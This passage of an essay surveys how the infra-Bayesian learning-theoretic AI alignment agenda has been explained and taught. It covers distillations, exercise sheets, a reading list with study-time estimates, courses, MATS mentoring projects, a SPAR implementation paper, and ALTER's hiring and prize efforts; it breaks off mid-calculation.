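An agent that judges by the worst case never counts on an infinite reward, so it compares $100 with $1 and takes one box. The trick fails in some versions of the puzzle. If both boxes are clear and the player sees that the large prize is missing, nobody finds out what the player would have done with a full box, so a wrong prediction about that case never triggers the infinite reward. Larsen showed that giving the predictor a small chance of error fixes this, because every case then has some chance of happening.

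A commenter objected that the first example needed no new theory, since one could give wrong predictions a probability of zero. Larsen agreed that an existing approach, evidential decision theory, gives the same answer there. The new theory differs from it in puzzles where the agent has to consider branches of the future it has already ruled out.

Larsen's explanation leaves out the part of infra-Bayesianism that deals with those branches. He calls any convex set of distributions an infradistribution, without the scales and offsets that the three-ball urn required. He mentioned affine measures only when a commenter asked how the sets worked. Another reader wrote that infradistributions now felt really intuitive, much like probabilities given as intervals. That describes credal sets fairly well, but the reader would have had to relearn what "infradistribution" means before reading the original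 posts.

*Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* applies the update rule to one concrete infradistribution and finds that the result becomes extremely sensitive to outliers when the agent cares a lot about things that its earlier observations made unlikely. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes explains the purpose of the whole agenda. Kosoy starts from precise criteria that would make any algorithm safe, then looks for algorithms that provably meet them, whereas many researchers start from a kind of algorithm that might lead to advanced AI and try to make it safe. Byrnes presents regret bounds, traps and infra-Bayesianism as parts of Kosoy's plan.

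### Exercises and videos

None of these explanations gave readers much to do. Appel thought that people who wanted to prove their own results, or to use the theory casually on other problems, would learn more by reinventing it. In *Infra-Exercises, Part 1*, Appel, Jack Parker and Connall Garrod (2022) published a sheet of problems meant to lead these people through most of the basic theory. Parker, Garrod and Larsen had added definitions, proof sketches and commentary during a summer research programme, and several volunteers had tested the problems.

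*Infra-Exercises, Part 1* begins with functions of a single number. In solutions posted under it, one reader proves that a concave function, whose graph bends like a hill, equals at every point the lowest of the straight lines that lie on or above it. For example, the lines *y* = *x* and *y* = 0.5*x* + 0.2 cross at *x* = 0.4. The lower of the two is *x* up to that point and 0.5*x* + 0.2 beyond it, so the graph climbs steeply and then more gently.

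The next problems also require that the function never fall, be at least zero at *x* = 0, and never rise faster than *x*. The reader proves that the straight lines above it must then meet the same conditions, so each has a slope between 0 and 1 and a value of at least zero at *x* = 0. Such a line is an affine measure for a world with only one possible outcome. Its slope is the scale λ, and its value at *x* = 0 is the offset *b*.

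Later problems replace *x* with a payoff function, which gives a number for every outcome, and replace the straight lines with affine measures over all the outcomes. By the end, the reader has shown that any way of valuing payoffs that meets the conditions is a worst case over some set of affine measures. The conditions don't mention a worst case or an opponent, so a reader who accepts them has derived the pessimism that most introductions present as an assumption. At this point the solver commented, "Oh hey, worst case selection! That's neat."

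At least one other reader finished the sheet and posted complete solutions on a blog. One commenter warned that people without a background in mathematics might get stuck, or believe they had proved something when they hadn't, and wanted a guide to writing proofs. Appel conceded the sheet was some distance from most of the later research. He said more sheets were coming, and that he would publish them unpolished if nobody had time to polish them.

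Parker and Garrod released a series of eight videos three weeks after the sheet. The first four cover background, and the others explain infra-Bayesianism, its place in Kosoy's agenda and an alignment proposal that might use it. They made the series for people who only wanted to know what the theory was and for future researchers who needed an overview before the technical material. Parker advised watching the videos before attempting the exercises, which can otherwise feel like a big abstract problem set with no connection to alignment.

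The team recorded spending about 400 hours in total learning the theory, mainly by working on Appel's original exercises, and then about 320 hours writing, filming and editing. Appel mentored them throughout, and Kosoy checked the last four videos. They expected parts of the video about the alignment proposal to be out of date before many people watched it, because Kosoy was changing the proposal so quickly.

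### The theory changes under the explanations

Two more explanations came out of a $500 bounty in 2023. The organiser had asked for an account in the language of game theory. Nobody wrote exactly that, he reported in *Result of the bounty contest to explain infra-Bayes*, but he gave most of the money to David Matolcsi for *A very non-technical explanation of the basics of infra-Bayesianism*. He considered it the best conceptual explanation so far and the only introduction with a significantly different frame from the original. Matolcsi had published a mostly critical review of the theory two months earlier, so he was able to explain it well without being convinced of its value.

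The other explanation, Lorxus's *Untangling Infrabayesianism*, is 28 pages long and written for people who know basic topology, linear algebra and a little measure theory. Lorxus criticized the notation in the original posts as often unclear, unintuitive or missing, and told readers that it would help *not* to know that notation well. The text uses its own notation and ends with a dictionary for translating between the two.

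A reader who lacked the prerequisites wrote that both versions were incomprehensible and guessed that the agent keeps a convex set of distributions, discards any that its observations rule out, and judges actions by their lowest expected value over the rest. The reader suspected this was wrong but did not know why, and asked whether the only remedy was studying topology and measure theory in full. This guess omits the scales and offsets. The three-ball urn shows why the agent needs them using nothing harder than fractions, so for this question at least, the reader needed a better example rather than more mathematics.

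Another commenter wanted an explanation in very simple words. The reply was that this might no longer make sense because the foundations had changed so much. Appel had described one such change before the 2022 distillations appeared. The Nirvana trick had begun as a "weird hack that happens to work", but it now followed directly from a more elegant version of the mathematics, so people who had learned it as a hack had learned more than they needed to.

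Kosoy and Appel now recommend Gelb's 2025 sequence, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, in place of their own 2020 introduction. Gelb starts with the failures of Bayesian learning and then teaches ordinary reinforcement-learning theory, including regret and traps, before she introduces any infra-Bayesian concept. She uses only credal sets in the first four parts and leaves the more general objects to the fifth and last. The proofs are in separate posts, and the overview lists no exercises.

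The fourth part also brings readers close to current research. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, the present state and the agent's action determine the probability of each next state. Gelb describes a version in which they determine only a credal set of probabilities. Suppose a robot tracks which room it is in but not its position within the room. Its chance of reaching the corridor in one step depends on that position, so no single probability is right, but a set of probabilities can cover every position. The robot can then plan with a few rooms instead of thousands of positions and still have a guarantee about its performance in the real building. Gelb gives an algorithm for finding the best policy when the number of steps is limited, and she covers the known regret bounds.

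Some results appear only in the old posts, so a researcher who needs one of them still has to learn the obsolete notation.

### The reading list

People who wanted to do research needed to learn much more than infra-Bayesianism. By 2023 Kosoy was getting more and more requests for a self-study list. She had been sending one out privately because she thought it wasn't good enough to publish, and she hadn't read every book on it from cover to cover. That November she decided a flawed list was better than none and published the *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list*, which she has kept more or less up to date. She also uses it with her trainees at MATS.

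The latest version of the list, to which Kosoy added a reinforcement-learning textbook, has 37 entries. This counts infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning and formal computational realism as one entry each, though each topic has several texts.

The list gives no study times, so the estimate below assumes 40 hours for a textbook and 15 hours for a paper, video or other short entry. It leaves out two alternatives and six bonus items. Kosoy recommends particular chapters or parts for 12 of the 16 textbooks, and most textbooks would take more than 40 hours to study in full.

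| Field | Entries | Textbooks in the estimate | Shorter entries in the estimate | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and theoretical computer science | 8 | 8 | 0 | 320 |
| AI theory | 10 | 7 | 0 | 280 |
| Reinforcement-learning theory | 8 | 1 | 7 | 145 |
| Agent foundations, including the LTA | 6 | 0 | 6 | 90 |
| Bonus materials | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 37 | 16 | 13 | 835 |

At 20 hours a week, 835 hours is about ten months of study. Someone who already knows the mathematics in the first row would need about six months. If the assumed times are wrong by up to a factor of two, the total could be between about 420 and 1,670 hours. The agent-foundations row is probably the least accurate, because 15 hours is very little for all of infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning.

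More than two thirds of the estimated time goes on standard mathematics and AI theory that a student could learn at a good university, so even a perfect introduction to infra-Bayesianism would shorten only a small part of the preparation. The standard material is useful even to someone who later leaves Kosoy's program.

### Lectures and a six-week course

Kosoy's own lectures cover the material that universities don't teach. She gave them to her trainees in the Winter 2024 cohort of MATS and released the recordings in October 2024 to complement the reading list, apologising for the sound quality. The lectures include much of the agenda but not infra-Bayesian physicalism.

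In January 2025, Gergely Szucs and Kōshin announced a six-week online course on the standard material in learning theory, to begin that March. Szucs, who worked at ALTER, had a doctorate in mathematics from Stanford and had spent two years working with Kosoy on the LTA. Kōshin, from the Monastic Academy, helped organise the course. Each week would include a one-hour lecture, a one-hour discussion and about two hours of problems.

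The course was for people with the skills of a university mathematics student, with or without a degree. Applicants had to submit solutions to a fairly easy problem and a hard one, and the organisers accepted partial answers. They wanted a group of similar ability who would commit to every session. Participants paid a $200 fee and got back $25 for each week they attended and the last $50 for completing the course. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, provided the money for the refunds.

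Szucs wrote a set of questions for an AI safety workshop in the summer of 2024. He and Kōshin then wanted to teach everything someone would need to answer them, but realised this would take a long course, and ran a six-week trial. The trial totalled 24 hours, about 3 per cent of the time estimated for the reading list, and was meant to stop well before infra-Bayesianism.

A standard first result in learning theory shows why people would start there. Suppose a learner has 1,000 hypotheses for sorting examples into two classes, and one of them is exactly right. To be 99 per cent sure of finding a hypothesis that is wrong at most 5 per cent of the time, it needs at most

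ln(1,000/0.01)/0.05 ≈ 230 examples.

If no hypothesis is exactly right, the learner can only hope to do nearly as well as the best one. To be 99 per cent sure of coming within 5 percentage points of it, about

2 ln(2 × 1,000/0.01)/0.05² ≈ 9,800 examples

are enough. The guarantee is weaker and costs far more data, but it survives without realizability. As Appel and Kosoy pointed out in their 2020 introduction, theorists have classical results of this kind for prediction but few for reinforcement learning, where the learner's actions affect what it sees next. A student who knows the easier case can see what infra-Bayesianism is supposed to add.

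Szucs, who posts as Yegreg, said before the course that there were no concrete plans to repeat it but that he would probably record the lectures. In October 2025, Kosoy released recordings of lectures and homework discussions organised by Szucs and Alex Flint, along with the assignments and lecture notes, in *Lectures on statistical learning theory for alignment* (Kosoy, 2025). These appear to come from the same course. The recordings show that students took part, but neither the organisers nor Kosoy said how many applied, enrolled, finished or went on to research. According to a comment under the release, there were still no plans for another round, but the organisers wanted to hear from people who would take part.

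### Whether poor explanations kept researchers away

Better explanations had not ended the shortage of researchers by the end of 2024, which suggests that unclear writing was not the main obstacle. Newcomers by then had the podcast, several distillations, an exercise sheet, two sets of videos and a reading list, but Kosoy wrote around that time that competent researchers were still the bottleneck. The requests for a reading list suggest that interest had grown, and there might have been even fewer researchers without the explanations. Gelb's sequence, the most thorough introduction, came later and is too recent to have had much effect on the number of people who finish the preparation and do research.

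Some people who learned the theory well had support beyond the written material. Shimi could ask Kosoy and Appel every question. Appel mentored Parker and Garrod's team, which also had hundreds of hours for the work. Szucs worked with Kosoy for two years, while writing about infra-Bayesian logic and about quantum mechanics in infra-Bayesian physicalism. These people wrote or taught, so they are easier to find than someone who learned alone and did neither. The readers who posted full solutions to the exercises may have needed no such help, but they were proving results that Appel already knew.

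The next step is to find a new problem. One reader of *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* asked whether there was a list of open, tractable problems, and whether Kosoy and Appel would publish in a journal, since citable work might attract more researchers. Nobody replied there. Kosoy's status report of April 2023 later described many open problems, but the reader may have moved on by then.

A commenter on Demski's advertisement, who had read four of the posts before realising that they were original research and not a report on an established theory, offered another explanation for the shortage. The commenter compared infra-Bayesianism with causal graphs, diagrams of cause and effect that Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s and that took decades to become widely known. The comparison suggests that slow progress is normal for a new theory, though this is less reassuring to people who think advanced AI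 may arrive within that time.

The program clearly lost readers because of poor exposition, and examples, exercises and conversation seem to have brought some of them back. There is much weaker evidence that poor exposition was the main thing keeping *researchers* away. They also needed months of mathematical study, a reason to think it worthwhile, and someone who could tell them what to try next. Alongside the October 2025 lectures, Kosoy told people who felt ready to start research to apply to work with her.

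## Mentored research projects

From the winter of 2022, people who felt ready for research on the LTA could apply to work with Kosoy through MATS. The program divides its trainees, called scholars, into streams, and everyone in a stream works under one mentor on that mentor's subject. Kosoy gave the scholars in her stream a problem she considered worth solving and commented on their drafts.

### How a stream works

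*SERI MATS Program* (Kidd, Warlop and Smith, 2022) invited applications in October 2022 for a cohort in which each scholar would do a research project with a mentor. Applicants answered questions set by the mentor, some of them hard. Training and a short research sprint took place online, and the main part of the program took place in Berkeley, California. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker, offered scholars $6,000 for completing the training and $16,000 for completing the rest of the program. Mentors chose the initial research directions and met their scholars for an hour or two a week.

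For her stream in the winter of 2023–24, Kosoy wanted people who had already proved difficult original theorems and could turn a vague idea into rigorous mathematics. *Agent Foundations*, the MATS page describing the stream, also listed a background in the theory of computation, probability, topology and functional analysis among the qualifications. Applicants had to solve several mathematical problems. After the deadline, one person who had looked at the problems wrote that two could probably be solved with tedious proofs, but did not see how to approach another.

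Scholars had a weekly one-hour group video call with Kosoy and received detailed feedback on their drafts. Between calls they could message her on Slack, and she usually replied within a day or two.

Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues reviewed that cohort for MATS and counted 429 applicants for 63 places with 20 mentors. Individual mentors accepted between 2.6 and 33 per cent of their applicants. Scholars could receive $4,800 a month, more than twice the average amount that former scholars said they would have accepted. MATS couldn't afford every scholar its mentors wanted, so its managers allotted places according to how much they thought one more scholar would add to each stream.

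The mentors' time was scarce too. Of the mentors who answered a survey, 95 per cent said time spent on another scholar would have come out of their own projects. This is especially difficult for a program like the LTA, where the mentor also finds the research problems.

### What the scholars wrote

Membership in Kosoy's stream has to be partly inferred, because LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism*, the forum's list of posts on the theory, gives authors and dates but no mentors. A paper by Nur (Ali) Çataltepe names Kosoy as the mentor. Szucs put "SERI MATS Research Sprint" in the title of his first post and later worked with her. Matolcsi wrote *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* during a MATS scholarship. The table includes Viktoria Malyasova and the forum member hannagabor only because the subjects and dates of their posts fit the stream.

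| Cohort | Scholar | Work | Later work on the LTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2022–23 | Gergely Szucs | Posts on non-unitary quantum logic (February 2023), infra-Bayesian logic (July 2023) and quantum mechanics (February 2024) | Worked at ALTER and taught the 2025 course |
| Winter 2022–23 | David Matolcsi | Comparison of performance guarantees (February 2023) | Non-technical explanation in April 2023; no later post on the list |
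| Probably winter 2022–23 | Viktoria Malyasova | Fixed points in mortal population games (March 2023) | No later post on the list |
| Winter 2023–24 | Nur (Ali) Çataltepe | Paper on string machines (May 2024) | Unknown |
| Probably winter 2023–24 | hannagabor | Infra-Bayesian haggling (May 2024) | No later post on the list |

In October 2023 Kosoy wrote that one scholar from the 2022 cohort, probably Szucs, now held a long-term position working on the agenda. Kosoy also wrote that the cohort's most impressive work was still unpublished, so the posts are an incomplete record of what the scholars did. Szucs is the only one of the five who visibly stayed with the program for long. The LessWrong list runs to December 2025, but the others may have continued their research without posting about it.

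Matolcsi's project assessed what infra-Bayesianism had achieved on performance guarantees compared with classical learning theory. He took his theorems from the existing literature and Kosoy's writings rather than developing new mathematics. He published it on the same day as his mostly critical review. A stream can therefore also produce an informed critic, and very few people were able to be one for the LTA.

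Szucs worked on the larger question of how an agent should value outcomes in a quantum world. Quantum mechanics gives each possible history of the world an amplitude, a number from which physicists calculate probabilities. In comments on his quantum-mechanics post, Szucs, writing as Yegreg, explained why two simpler approaches don't work well. An agent that prepares for the worst possible world ignores the amplitudes, so it counts a wildly improbable world as much as a likely one. The usual method is to turn the amplitudes into probabilities and minimise expected loss, but somebody first has to choose which collection of worlds to count, and the expected loss depends on that choice.

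Infra-Bayesian physicalism avoids the choice by making the agent's losses depend on which computations are running in the world. Two descriptions of physics may differ on what exists and still include the same running computations. Szucs published this work almost exactly a year after his research-sprint post, so it took far longer than a MATS stream.

### A project on compact hypotheses

Çataltepe's project is a better guide to what a scholar can do in a few months. It began with the problem of making learning algorithms efficient. A learner can represent a hypothesis about its environment as an automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads symbols. Çataltepe and Kosoy (2024) write in *Time complexity for deterministic string machines* that the running time of existing algorithms often grows with the number of states, and that a hypothesis with a short description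 can have a huge number of them.

Suppose a single automaton has to track 20 lamps, each with its own switch. It needs a state for every combination of on and off, which makes 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states. A person would instead describe 20 two-state machines, with 40 states in total. An algorithm that works through the million states does needless work, because the same hypothesis fits in a few lines.

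String machines are a way of keeping the short description. Kosoy had sketched them in a forum post, and Çataltepe's job was to make the deterministic ones precise. The basic component is a transducer, an automaton that produces output as it reads. In a string machine, this output is a recipe for building something, with blanks that another machine's output can fill. One machine can feed its output to the next. It can also build a new machine for a special component to run, which lets the system do computations that need more than a fixed amount of memory.

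This freedom makes it easy to build a machine that never finishes in reasonable time. If a machine doubles its stored output at every symbol, the output will be more than a billion times longer after 30 symbols. To prevent this, Çataltepe and Kosoy give every piece of output a degree, a whole number that measures its complexity, and add up the degrees when pieces are joined. Each stored piece also has a limit of the form *ax* + *b*. After the machine reads an input of degree ℓ, the new piece may have a degree of at most

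*a*(*x* + ℓ) + *b*.

The limit applies separately to the number multiplying *x* and to the constant. If *a* = 3 and *b* = 0, the stored piece has degree 3*x*. After an input symbol of degree 1, the limit is 3*x* + 3. The machine may add new material of degree up to 3, but it may not double what it has, because that would give 6*x*, and the number multiplying *x* may not exceed 3. After 30 such symbols, it can have added at most 90 to the degree.

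Çataltepe and Kosoy use rules of this kind to prove conditions under which a string machine runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of its input size. They call the results elementary. The paper has no learning algorithm or regret bound, and it leaves out the probabilistic machines in Kosoy's sketch. It also leaves open whether one of its main constructions has a further property that category theorists would look for.

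In a few months, the project produced exact definitions and some first theorems for an idea that had been a sketch. This is useful work, and Kosoy probably could not have done it for every idea on her list. But few people have used it. MATS's *Winter 2024*, a page on the same cohort, listed three citations for the paper as of August 2026, and 449 for another scholar's paper on language models that prefer their own writing. The gap mostly reflects how many people work on language models. Still, a program short of researchers needs readers who might build on its results, and this paper has attracted few.

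Kosoy also chose the problem. Çataltepe practised turning someone else's idea into mathematics, which a contributor needs to do well, but a successor would also have to decide whether string machines were worth formalising.

### The summer programme that Kosoy could not fund

Kosoy also tried to organise mentoring outside MATS. She planned an internship programme in Israel but postponed it indefinitely in October 2023 because of the war. In February 2025, she proposed a three-month programme to run from the end of May until the end of August (Kosoy (2025), *[Closed] Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*).

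She expected most applicants to be doctoral students or postdocs in mathematics or computer science. Formal credentials weren't required, but applicants had to have proved non-trivial original theorems, and a strong candidate would have at least one paper or something comparable. Everyone would take a test with several mathematical problems. She expected to accept two to four people, who would receive a stipend, talk to her by video every week and spend two weeks together at a workshop in Israel or Europe. The best of them would be prime candidates for the research grants and jobs she hoped to create.

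Participants would choose a project from Kosoy's list, alone or in a group. A typical project would take an existing idea in the LTA and explain it in more detail or more rigorously than anyone had before, perhaps with proofs of some basic results. Kosoy compared the projects' difficulty to that of her MATS scholars' projects. String machines were on the list again, along with the question of which decision rules for credal sets an agent can learn.

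Kosoy published examples from the list only after a reader, Vinayak Pathak, commented that applying would take significant time and that it would be nice to know the topics first. Kosoy later commented that interest had been modest, and asked people who had decided against applying what had held them back. One person replied that they had put off deciding until after Szucs and Kōshin's learning-theory course, which had seemed connected to the programme. One reply is little evidence of why others didn't apply. But the requirements alone would have kept the numbers down, because applicants had to be able to prove new theorems, take AI alignment seriously as a career and have a free summer.

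Kosoy was offering to train the researchers her research agenda lacked, but the programme never ran. She added a note to the announcement saying it would not take place that year because of a lack of funding. Modest interest might still have filled two to four places, so money was probably the more immediate obstacle. She gave no budget, but at the rate MATS paid in the winter of 2023–24, stipends for four people for three months would have been $57,600, not counting travel, the workshop and Kosoy's own time.

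She told people who still wanted her as a mentor to consider the PIBBSS Fellowship, which brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety. It is unclear whether anyone came to the LTA through the fellowship.

By October 2026 Pathak and Kosoy were both at CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, and had written a paper together. Pathak mentions in his forum comments that he had already written a few papers on learning theory when he asked about the programme. He was also the reader who answered Gelb's argument about irreflexivity with a black box. In another comment, made before he published on the programme, he suggested a different way of using credal sets to define regret and asked what was known about it.

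Kosoy's 2024 thesis did not show that a computer could run its algorithm in a reasonable time. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a special case. Apart from logarithmic factors, the algorithm's regret grows as the square root of the number of rounds, *T*. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, so efficient algorithms for those are unlikely to exist.

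The main idea is easiest to see in a simpler algorithm that they present as a warm-up. The true hypothesis is a set of linear equations connecting each arm with its possible average outcomes, and the learner doesn't know the equations. It keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that represents the combinations of arm and outcome it has learned to expect. It plays one arm for a block of *n* rounds and averages the outcomes to reduce the noise. If the average falls outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. Each enlargement increases the volume by a constant factor, which limits how many there can be. Apart from smaller factors, the regret is at most

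*n* + *T*/√*n*.

Long blocks make the first term large, and short blocks leave too much noise. The best compromise is *n* = *T*^(2/3). For a million rounds, this gives blocks of 10,000 and makes each term 10,000. The square root of a million is only 1,000, so the improvement in the final algorithm is substantial.

The LTA has had too few theorems of this kind. This one came from a collaborator who already did research in a neighbouring field and needed to learn the program's questions, but not how to prove theorems.

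### A stream with another mentor

In the spring of 2026, 14 trainees worked on infra-Bayesianism without Kosoy as their mentor. Paul Rapoport, of the University of Chicago, led the group through SPAR, a program that pairs trainees with alignment researchers. Many of the trainees were at universities in the Americas and Europe. They and Rapoport wrote what they describe as the first working implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement-learning agent. A workshop at a 2026 reinforcement-learning conference accepted their paper (Aryal et al.).

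The agent can combine hypotheses in two ways. If it has grounds for assigning them probabilities, it takes a weighted average, as a Bayesian would. If it has none, which is called Knightian uncertainty, it keeps all the hypotheses and uses the one that gives the lowest value. The two operations can be nested, so an agent may have ordinary probabilities for how often each arm gives a reward and Knightian uncertainty about whether the arms are safe.

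At each step, the agent picks the policy with the best worst-case value from a list of candidates, some of which choose at random. It then updates its beliefs with the rule that keeps the value of ruled-out branches. For ordinary arms, it only has to remember the number of pulls and wins for each one.

The team first checked the program against a case with a known answer. With a single affine measure there is no worst case to choose, so the agent should behave exactly like a Bayesian one. It did in four different two-armed problems.

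In the next experiment, the first arm gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change every round, and an opponent may be choosing them. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, because that guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. At worst, it averages 0.3 less per round than the first arm would have given, when the first arm's probability is 0.7 and the second's is 0.4. An agent that always pulls the first arm can average 0.5 less than the second arm would have given, when the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8.

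The comparison is less impressive than it looks, because Aryal and colleagues gave their Bayesian agents priors that put all the weight on one corner of the permitted range. They point out that a Bayesian agent that treated every permitted pair of probabilities as equally likely would also pull the second arm. The experiment shows that a Bayesian has to choose a prior and might choose badly.

A harder test added a trap. One arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In risky worlds, but not safe ones, the 0.7 arm sometimes gives a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about which kind of world it is in, while the Bayesian agents start with a probability for each kind. "Greedy" agents take the action that currently looks best. Agents that use Thompson sampling draw a hypothesis at random,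 according to their current probabilities, and act as if it were true.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, expects 99% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, expects 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
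| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling, expects 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

These numbers fit runs of 100 rounds in which the trapped arm has a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe. Its average reward is then 0.7 − 10 = −9.3, which is 9.6 worse than the other arm. Pulling the trapped arm once gives a regret of 9.6, and pulling it in every round gives 960. The Bayesian with the wrong prior would learn its mistake from the first catastrophe, but at those odds it often has to wait for most of the run.

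That prior was very bad. If a Bayesian gives the risky world a probability *r*, the higher-reward arm is worth 0.7 − 10*r* on average, which falls below 0.3 once *r* is more than 4 per cent. A Bayesian that initially considered the two kinds of world equally likely would therefore also have avoided the trap once it knew which arm was which. The infra-Bayesian agent has the advantage of not needing a number for *r*, but an ordinary agent would have been fine for a designer who was merely unsure.

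Aryal and colleagues openly report that the infra-Bayesian agent did poorly in the safe worlds. Each pull of the worse arm there adds 0.4 to the regret, so the median regret of 39.6 means that in the median run the agent pulled that arm in 99 of 100 rounds. It avoided the better arm because, in the worst case, that arm has the trap. The Bayesian agent with the right prior usually pulled the worse arm only once.

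Their version of Newcomb's problem has $1 in the clear box and a possible $10 in the closed one. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking one box earns 10α on average, and taking both earns 1 + 10(1 − α). The two are equal when α = 0.55. The program followed the best policy, taking one box when the predictor was more accurate than that and both when it was less accurate.

Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes however good the predictor is, because the choice can't change what is already in them. The infra-Bayesian agent does better, but the team had given it all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and had let the predictor respond directly to its policy, so it had nothing to learn. Any program that compared policies with those two formulas would get the same answer without using credal sets or a worst case. The experiment confirms that the code can handle a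 predictor, but it isn't much of a test of infra-Bayesianism.

### Working without the architect

The SPAR project shows that people can now learn enough infra-Bayesianism from the written material to build something with it. The paper relies on the 2020 posts, the 2023 status report and Gelb's sequence, and Kosoy is not an author. Rapoport's group worked on a gap that the LTA's mathematicians had mostly left alone, so someone other than Kosoy decided that a problem was worth 14 people's time. If more mentors can do this, the number of trainees will no longer depend on Kosoy's time.

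But the paper also suggests what the group missed by working at a distance. It cites neither Kosoy's 2024 thesis nor the 2025 paper by Appel and Kosoy, although both are about regret in very similar problems. Aryal and colleagues measure regret against the best policy for the true environment, and they list as a limitation that their agent's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A mentor who knew the newer work would probably have noticed that, by Appel and Kosoy's worst-case measure, the agent in the experiment with the two uncertain arms has no regret, because it gets at least 0.4 a round, which is the best guarantee available.

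The choice of baselines also leaves the most distinctive part of the theory largely untested, because the results don't show whether the scales and offsets improve on simpler kinds of caution. All the rival agents are Bayesian. None judges by the worst case while applying Bayes' rule to each distribution separately, the method that reversed the player's plan in the three-ball urn. The paper discusses robust reinforcement learning, an established field whose algorithms also plan for the worst case, but doesn't run any of them.

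A workshop is a reasonable place for work at this stage, and acceptance there doesn't mean the method is ready for larger problems. The agent handles only problems with finitely many outcomes, few hypotheses and no states, so nothing it does changes the situation it faces next. Aryal and colleagues say that some work on multi-step decisions is already under way. Those decisions would be a much better test, because an agent that has to keep to a plan can lose something by updating in the wrong way.

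## Job offers and prizes

Mentoring takes up the architect's time, so a program gains a lot from people who don't need to be mentored. ALTER looked for such people twice in 2022, advertising a research job in April and announcing a $50,000 prize in September.

### The mathematician's job

Kosoy, who sat on the charity's board, wrote ALTER's *[Closed] Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda* to find a researcher to work with her on the LTA. Applicants needed a record of mathematical research with non-trivial original theorems and the ability to work with little or no guidance. The job paid $60,000 to $180,000 a year, and the researcher could work from most parts of the world.

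By June the mathematician Vadim Weinstein had accepted ALTER's offer and was likely to start in September or October. In January 2023 ALTER was excited about the potential of his work with Kosoy, but by the middle of that year it listed the hire among its missteps as "not as successful as hoped" (ALTER, 2023).

What he produced is unclear. ALTER's updates credit him with no theorem or paper, and LessWrong's list of posts on infra-Bayesianism has none under his name, though it omits some joint posts' authors. Funding may have been a problem as well as lack of guidance, because the grant that paid him came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed soon after he was due to start.

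Kosoy concluded that she should spend more time guiding later hires and should hire people only after she understood their concrete plans. ALTER also wanted a research manager but had no money for one.

The next person hired to work on the agenda fitted these lessons much better. By the end of 2023, a separate American project that ALTER supported had taken on Szucs, who had already published work on the agenda. He was finishing a project on infra-Bayesian physicalism and tentatively planned to move on to regret bounds and decision-estimation coefficients. In 2024 the American project also hired Appel, who had developed infra-Bayesianism with Kosoy. That May, ALTER (2024) described the American project's work as promising but reported "no additional concrete outputs". Appel and Kosoy's paper on regret bounds, which uses a decision-estimation coefficient, came out eleven months later and is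 the clearest result to follow any of these hires.

### The $50,000 prize

ALTER announced its prize around the time Weinstein was due to start. Kosoy wrote that hiring was her main reason for organising it. ALTER would consider the winners for research positions but did not promise to hire them. Contestants had just over a year, until 1 October 2023, and could enter alone or as a team.

They could choose from eight topics:

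- the mathematical properties of a definition of intelligence based on algorithmic information theory, which measures how simply something can be described;
- formal models of how an AI could learn a person's values, built on that definition;
- any of the research directions listed in Kosoy's article on infra-Bayesian physicalism;
- infra-Bayesian logic, especially its uses in reinforcement learning;
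- the behaviour of learning agents in population games, where each agent's environment contains other agents that are also learning;
- conjectures connecting superrationality, roughly the idea that similar reasoners should expect to make the same choice, with a variant of Nash equilibrium;
- the theory of a setting called infra-Bayesian Turing reinforcement learning;
- reinforcement learning with traps.

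The last topic, and the easiest to explain to an outsider, is finding the best policy for a Bayesian agent that might fall into a trap. This is NP-hard if the policy can be anything. A contestant could ask whether the problem gets easier when the policy has only a fixed number of internal states. Another suggestion was to start from a policy known to be safe and improve on it.

A winning entry had to contain either a new theorem that was difficult to prove or a new, unexpected definition with an array of natural properties. Kosoy gave four examples of work that would have been substantial enough when it was new, including the central definition of infra-Bayesian physicalism, with the theorems about it, and a definition from *Basic Inframeasure Theory*, one of Appel's 2020 posts. A newcomer therefore had to produce work comparable to that of the theory's two founders, who knew the topic better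 than anyone.

Kosoy would pick three finalists, and each of the four judges would then score each finalist from 0 to 4. The main prize required at least 12 of the 16 possible points, so an entry that got a zero from one judge could win it only with full marks from the other three. ALTER would announce the winner but not the scores.

ALTER promised contestants no mentoring, and counted this as one of the contest's advantages because it would identify researchers who could manage with minimal guidance. Kosoy did expect to comment on well-written research proposals, and she and Appel often answered technical questions on Discord. By the middle of 2023 she had decided that her own hires needed more guidance, but the contest was still selecting for people who needed very little.

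One reader praised the long deadline. Another was excited about the prize but wrote, "Sadly, I'm far from good enough to make any sort of meaningful contributions here." Somebody later asked whether anyone had entered and was told that there had been one submission, which did not merit the prize. It was presumably by Lorxus, who also wrote *Untangling Infrabayesianism* and who posted *My submission to the ALTER Prize* on the last day of the contest.

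### What an entry was worth

Even a capable mathematician had little financial reason to enter. If an entrant works for *h* hours and has a probability *p* of winning, the prize is worth on average

50,000 × *p*/*h*

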